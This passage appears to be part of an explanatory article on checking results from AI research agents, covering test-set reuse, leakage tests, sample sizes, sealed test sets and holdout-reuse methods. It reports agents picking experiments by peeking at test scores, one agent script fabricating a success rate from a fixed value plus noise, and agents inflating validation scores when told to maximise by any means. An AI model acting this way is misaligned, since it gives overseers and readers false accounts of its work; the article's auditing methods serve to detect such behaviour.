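Luo and colleagues did find test-set reuse. Both systems try several experiments and use a language model to judge which one to develop or report. The researchers gave that judge five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate by training and validation had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. They ran the selection 200 times for each system under each condition.

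| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best by training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst by training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A judge that ignored the test scores would have chosen about the same candidates both times. But The AI Scientist v2 picked the weakest candidate almost half the time once that candidate had the highest test score. The experiment does not measure how much choosing by test score inflates the systems' reported scores.

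Someone who reads the final script or re-runs it faithfully would probably miss this fault, because the script may contain only the winning experiment. The logs record how many other experiments the system tried and which scores it saw before it chose.

The systems' choice of benchmark can also make a result look better than it should, even without a leak. When The AI Scientist v2 was shown the best published score on each of 20 benchmarks, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it was not shown the scores.

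### How much do logs and code help an auditor?

Luo and colleagues next tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025, could detect such faults. For leakage, they assembled 200 examples, half of which contained a leak. Since they had found no natural cases, they created the leaks by hand, changing the code so that the training data included the test data and editing the logs to match.

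| Evidence given to the auditor | Accuracy | Leaks detected | False alarms on sound projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 45.5% | 47% | 56% |
| Paper, logs and code | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than guessing. Adding the logs and code made it useful. For selection by test score, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.0%. The table does not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both with every AI-written paper.

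Half of these examples contained a leak, which is probably far more than in practice. In the audit of 96 repositories, 7.3% did. At that rate, 1,000 projects would include 73 with leaks. The auditor would flag 61 of them and 204 projects without leaks, so only 23% of its warnings would be correct. Fewer than 2% of the 735 unflagged projects would have a leak. A checker can therefore use an audit of this quality to decide where to look first, but someone must confirm each warning.

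The hand-made leaks were also blatant. A model might do worse on subtle ones, such as a filled-in table from another research team. A newer model would probably do better on both kinds.

### Changing one thing and running again

A checker can test directly for a suspected leak by changing one part of the pipeline, re-running it on the old data and comparing the new score with the one a sound pipeline should give. Four such changes can detect most of the leaks in the earlier sections, but each misses some.

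| Change | Leaks it can expose | Leaks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | Preparation steps that use test labels; test-set reuse, if the code repeats the search | Target leakage, duplicates already in the data, scaling on all rows, contamination |
| Split before preparing the data | Preprocessing leakage of every kind | Target leakage, duplicate or related cases, test-set reuse, contamination |
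| Remove duplicates | Exact copies in training and test data | Near-copies, related cases and all leaks that do not involve copies |
| Drop a suspect input | Target leakage through that input | Leaks through inputs that nobody suspects |

A checker can shuffle the labels at random and rerun the whole pipeline. The shuffled labels have no relation to the inputs, so a sound pipeline should do no better than guessing. In the simulation with 50 cases and 5,000 random inputs, the flawed pipeline still reports an error of about 3% after the shuffle, because it again picks the 100 inputs that happen to match the new labels. A pipeline that chooses its inputs inside each fold reports an error of about 50%.

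The checker must shuffle the labels before the first step that uses them. If the checker shuffles them after the pipeline has chosen its 100 inputs, those inputs no longer match the labels. The error then rises to about 50%, which makes the flawed pipeline look sound.

Chance also affects the score, especially when the test set is small. Yang and colleagues give a short script with 200 cases, 10,000 random inputs and random labels. It chooses 25 inputs using the whole table before splitting the data, and reports an accuracy of 76%. By default, the software puts a quarter of the cases, here 50, in the test set, so guessing would seldom score above 64%. Repeating the shuffle many times and averaging the scores would make the test more sensitive.

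Shuffling the labels would probably have exposed the first civil-war leak too, because the procedure that filled the gaps would have used the shuffled labels in the same way. It would not have exposed the other leak, in Kaufman's study, because a column that records real civil wars does not predict shuffled labels. The score would fall to chance, as it would without a leak.

Shuffling the labels can miss duplicates for a similar reason. If a row appears in both the training and the test data, an ordinary shuffle usually gives its two copies unrelated labels, so memorising one copy no longer helps with the other. The checker can prevent this by giving all copies of a row the same new label. The same approach works for patients with several records, provided that each patient has only one label. A model that recognises patients will then score above chance on a random split, even though the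 labels are random.

Shuffling can also catch some fabricated numbers. One agent's script produced a success rate of 85.5% by adding noise to a fixed value. The rate did not depend on any data, so changing the data would not have affected it.

A checker can split the data first, then fit every preparation step on the training rows alone. This corrected the error estimate in the simulation, but it requires the unprepared data. To correct Muchlinski's study, Kapoor and Narayanan used a version of the data that still had its missing values. No split of the filled-in table would have removed the leak.

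A small change in score after this repair is hard to interpret because a new split also changes which rows are in the test set. The checker should keep the same test rows where possible, or compare the two pipelines over many splits.

When the same rows appear in both the training and test files, it matters which copy the checker removes. In the SARCOS robot data, deleting the duplicates from the test file would leave four rows, too few to measure a model's performance. Deleting them from the training file keeps the test file intact and leaves about 40,000 rows for training.

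A search for exact duplicates misses the nearly identical readings taken just before or after many of the test rows. To remove their influence, the checker would have to keep each stretch of the recording entirely in either the training set or the test set.

To test for leakage, a checker can remove a suspect column, retrain the model and see how much the score falls. If several columns reveal the answer, the checker has to remove them together. The civil-war dataset had at least three such columns. A model that lost one could have relied on the other two, so the score might have barely moved and the column would have seemed harmless.

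A large drop in the score does not prove a leak either, because removing a legitimate and useful input, such as age in a model of heart disease, also lowers it. The re-run measures how much the model depends on the input. LeakBench's provenance check tests when the information became available, which determines whether the model should have had it.

None of these four changes exposes contamination in a base model, because the model keeps whatever it learned before the agent downloaded it. Shuffling the answers does not help, since a model that reproduces the original answers will score as badly against the shuffled ones as a model that was not trained on the questions. A checker could replace the base model with one whose training ended before the benchmark appeared, but an older model is usually weaker in other ways, so a lower score could reflect either that weakness or the absence of contamination.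 Some detectors use the old questions, but they miss many cases, and new questions with a matched control remain the stronger test.

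## How much new data is needed, and how often can it be used?

A few hundred independent new cases can reveal a large inflation in a score, and a few thousand can reveal an inflation of two percentage points. How often those cases can be reused depends mainly on whether anyone sees the scores and builds the next model in response, and less on how many models are scored. An agent can revise its model in response to scores hundreds of times in one project, so the most reliable test set is one that stays hidden while models are being developed and that someone else then uses for scoring only once.

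### Sampling error

A checker who scores a frozen model on *n* independent cases gets an accuracy that varies by chance around the model's true accuracy *p*. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In about 95% of samples, the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy *p*. If *p* is 85%, the standard error is 0.357/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. A 95% margin of error of 5 points then requires (1.96 × 0.357/0.05)², or about 196 cases, and a margin of 2 points requires about 1,225. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

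The margin of error must be well below the inflation the checker wants to find. Suppose an agent reports 85% accuracy and the true accuracy is 80%. A test on 196 cases would show a statistically significant drop only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 430 cases. These figures treat the reported 85% as exact. If it came from a small test set, its own sampling error makes the comparison less certain.

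Rare outcomes need larger samples. In the MIMIC-IV hospital records, 2.0% of admissions ended in death, so 1,225 admissions would include only about 25 deaths. The share of deaths that a model flags would then have a margin of error of up to 20 percentage points.

### Why grouped cases count for fewer

The formula assumes that the model's errors on different cases are unrelated. If a model misreads one scan because of a patient's unusual anatomy, it will probably misread the patient's other scans too. Let each patient contribute *m* scans, and let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between the model's errors on two scans of the same patient. By a standard result in survey statistics, *n* scans are worth about

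*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With five scans from each of 200 patients and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 1,000 scans are worth 333 cases, and the margin at 85% accuracy grows from 2.2 to 3.8 points. Even an unlimited number of scans from these patients would be worth no more than 400 cases, so the checker should look for more patients instead.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case, a competition to decode brain recordings in which the test set had 4,058 recordings from only seven people. For a claim about new people, the number of people matters more than the number of recordings.

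### How reuse wears out a test set

Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on 1,000 coin-flip labels. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its measured score has a standard error of 1.6 points. The best of the 1,000 scores is about 3.2 standard errors above the average, so the winner scores about 55%. Re-running the winner with the same seed and labels will reproduce that score exactly, but on 1,000 new labels it would score about 50%.

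The best score from luck alone rises slowly with the number of guessers, and even a million guessers would raise it only to about 58%. If all the models existed before anyone saw a score, a checker can also correct for how many there are. Keeping a 2-point margin for 1,000 such models at once takes about 5,200 cases, compared with 1,225 for a single model.

The correction fails when the analyst uses earlier scores to design the next attempt, which is called adaptive reuse. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit a competition's leaderboard. The attacker submits many random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. With 1,000 guesses on 1,000 labels, the remaining guesses average about 51.3%. By a rough calculation, the majority vote of about 500 of them scores about 71%, although its true accuracy is still 50%. In the worst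 case, *k* adaptive attempts on *n* labels inflate the score in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), whereas picking the best of *k* fixed models inflates it by only about √((log *k*)/*n*).

Reusing held-out data can inflate scores even when nobody intends an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 random inputs. The analyst kept inputs whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution. A model that combined 500 of them scored over 63% on the held-out cases, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

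Human analysts tire of this work, but agents can continue for days. Luo and colleagues found that two research systems favoured candidates with high test scores, which shows how an agent can feed test results back into its choices.

### A sealed test set, scored once

A search cannot adapt to the test labels if nobody involved in it can read them or see a score based on them. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this protection to agents that model how drug molecules behave in the body. After each search, they froze the configuration with the best validation score, retrained it on the same training data and scored it once on the sealed test labels.

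The retrained pipelines reproduced their validation scores, as a faithful re-run should. But on one set of 22 tasks, the best change to the model code had raised the validation score by 4.1% relative to the baseline and the test score by only 0.3%. On another set of four tasks, adding outside data had raised the validation score by 2.2% but lowered the test score by 1.9%. Ning and colleagues suggest that lucky selection explains the first result and that a difference between the added data and the test data explains the second. Other gains carried over to the test data. On the same four tasks, a combination of changes chosen by validation score raised the test score by 4.2%.

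Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had an agent search for better ways to combine forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three searches ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin collected the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches had ended. The table gives each method's typical error relative to that of a simple average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 means the method did better than the average.

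| Search | Experiments | Error on search data | Error on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three methods looked better than the average during the search, but one was worse on the later data. The later period has only 36 quarters, and none of the differences in it is statistically significant. Shin adds that a language model may have learned about those years in training, so data absent from the agent's files may not be new to the model.

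Each sealed set supports only one round of decisions, which is the main drawback. If an agent revises its model after seeing the result, the next version needs new cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore limits its error guarantee to candidates that were final before a fresh sample was collected. Testing ten successive versions, each with a 2-point margin, would take 12,250 cases. Someone outside the project must also store the labels and run the model.

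### Revealing less with each score

When new cases are too expensive, the organiser can reuse a test set and limit what each score reveals. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule, a leaderboard publishes a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a step of one point and a best score of 80%, a submission that gets 80.6% is shown as 80%, and one that gets 81.4% is shown as 81%. A score can rise by a full point at most 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the labels.

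Under this rule, the worst-case error grows roughly with (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), far more slowly in *k* than on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt also applied a version that sets its own step size to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition. This changed a few places in the top ten, but the differences from the original ranking were not statistically significant. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the trial shows that the rule kept the ranking useful but does not show that it prevents overfitting.

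The rule hides small but real improvements, and it is weaker when a participant can open many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten cooperating agents with separate accounts could therefore require ten times as many test cases. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports another weakness, which allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

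Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout gives the analyst all the training data but places a program between the analyst and the held-out cases. For each model, the program takes these steps:

1. Compute the score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, return the training score. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
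3. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so its answers reveal almost nothing about any single case. In the simulation with 10,000 random inputs, it prevented the overfitting, although its answers could be wrong by up to 4 points, the size of the threshold.

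The formal guarantee requires much more data than the simulation suggests. With 1,000 questions, a 5-point tolerance, 95% confidence and a budget of just one, the theorem requires about 7 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires and say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. The method is also poorly suited to some models. A random forest often scores nearly 100% on its own training data, so almost every question about one would use up some of the budget.

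### How much harm has reuse done in practice?

Reusing a test set has usually done far less harm than the worst case allows. Kaggle divides each competition's test set into a public part, which it scores during the competition, and a private part, whose scores it reveals only at the end. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 classification competitions and found little or no overfitting. Even among the best submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or, like the brain-recording competition, a split that wasn't random.

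There are individual exceptions too. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team that led the public leaderboard in a particle-physics competition but finished eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, which is close to what an agent does.

Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason the harm is usually small is that an analyst who uses test scores only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is already following something like the Ladder rule. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related explanation on agents, that successful models are simple to describe and so cannot contain much information about particular test cases.

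Their agents built models for eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds, and saw a validation score each time. Scores on untouched data rose along with the validation scores throughout. When the researchers replaced the score with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", the agents did just as well or slightly better. The single bit also makes it practical to guarantee a margin of error for the validation score. Over 50 attempts, seven improvements can occur in about 14 million patterns, and the guarantee must cover the model that each pattern would have led to. But the margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of that number, so with 5,000 cases it only grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

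The result changed when agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means. The score improved at 102 points, and at 38 of them the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Bertran and colleagues then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens. It failed to reproduce the score in every one of the 38 cases and in 6 of the other 64. Unlike a faithful re-run, this test gives the agent no access to the validation cases that inflated the score.

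Some apparent overfitting is noise in how agents score themselves. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 30 Kaggle competitions for up to 72 hours. When agents chose their own validation splits, their average rank stayed at about the 56th percentile between 24 and 72 hours, because lucky splits and scoring bugs misled the search. With fixed splits and hidden labels, it rose from the 72nd to the 76th. Final models chosen on the reused set did about as well as those chosen on an untouched set, which suggests that the agents had not memorised the reused cases. The fixed splits kept 20% of the labelled data out of training.

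Many decisions can be mistaken even when the effect on the final score is small. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small language model propose up to eight changes to a forest-classification pipeline in each of 200 rounds. Every round used the same 2,000 test cases. They then checked each accepted change on 50,000 other cases.

| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | Share that did not help | True gain in accuracy | Overstatement of the gain |
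|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Strict test with an equal error allowance for every comparison | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE, Sun and colleagues' method | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

With the simplest rule, the final score was less than half a point too high, but nearly one in five accepted changes did not help. A reader could trust the final accuracy and still be misled about which changes had produced it. With 10,000 test cases, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, but about 17% of the accepted changes still did not help.

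REUSE returns to the search only which change, if any, it has accepted, and it divides a total error allowance among all possible sequences of decisions. If the total is 5%, each of eight candidates in the first round gets an allowance of 0.16%. By round 100, after three accepted changes, the allowance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so only a very large improvement could pass. REUSE reached almost the same accuracy as the simplest rule with about three changes per run instead of thirteen, which suggests that many of the thirteen contributed little.

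### An order of checks for one result

The checks that can be repeated should come before the one that uses up data. For a single result from an agent, a checker can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, including the population, the time of prediction, the measure and the smallest drop that would matter. Store a frozen copy of the model, the code and the data, and calculate how many sealed cases the test needs.
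2. Re-run the pipeline faithfully and compare the result with the reported number.
3. Read the code and logs, trace when each input became available, and use altered re-runs to test any suspected leak. Count how many attempts the agent scored on its test set.
4. If these checks find a fault, have the agent repair it and start again. The sealed data are still unused.
5. Have someone outside the project score the frozen model once on the sealed cases, using inputs saved before the outcome.

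A checker may still have all three results for a faulty pipeline, for example if the fault is found only after the sealed test. The table shows how to interpret each combination of results. "Agrees" means the sealed score is within the margin set in advance.

| Re-run | Code and provenance | Sealed score | Interpretation and next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | No fault found | Agrees | The evidence supports the score for cases like the sealed ones. |
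| Matches | No fault found | Lower | There may be a missed leak, contamination or test-set reuse, or the new cases may be harder. Compare the drop with that of a control model. |
| Matches | Fault found | Agrees | The fault did little harm, or the sealed data share it, as often happens with target leakage. Remove it and retrain. |
| Matches | Fault found | Lower | The fault is a likely cause. Repair it, measure the change and test the new model on new sealed cases. |
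| Differs | No fault found | Agrees | The model may be sound, but the report is wrong or lacks a seed or setting. Use the sealed score. |
| Differs | No fault found | Lower | Nothing supports the reported number. Use the sealed score and look for the cause of the mismatch. |
| Differs | Fault found | Either | Discard the reported number and repair the pipeline before any further test. |

The control model can use the same sealed cases if the checker froze it before seeing any score, because that is not adaptive reuse.

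A close match between the reported score and the score on new data is weak evidence when the new sample is small. If the agent reported 85% and the model gets 82% on 196 sealed cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 77% to 87%. The reported score could therefore be accurate, or it could be about eight points too high.
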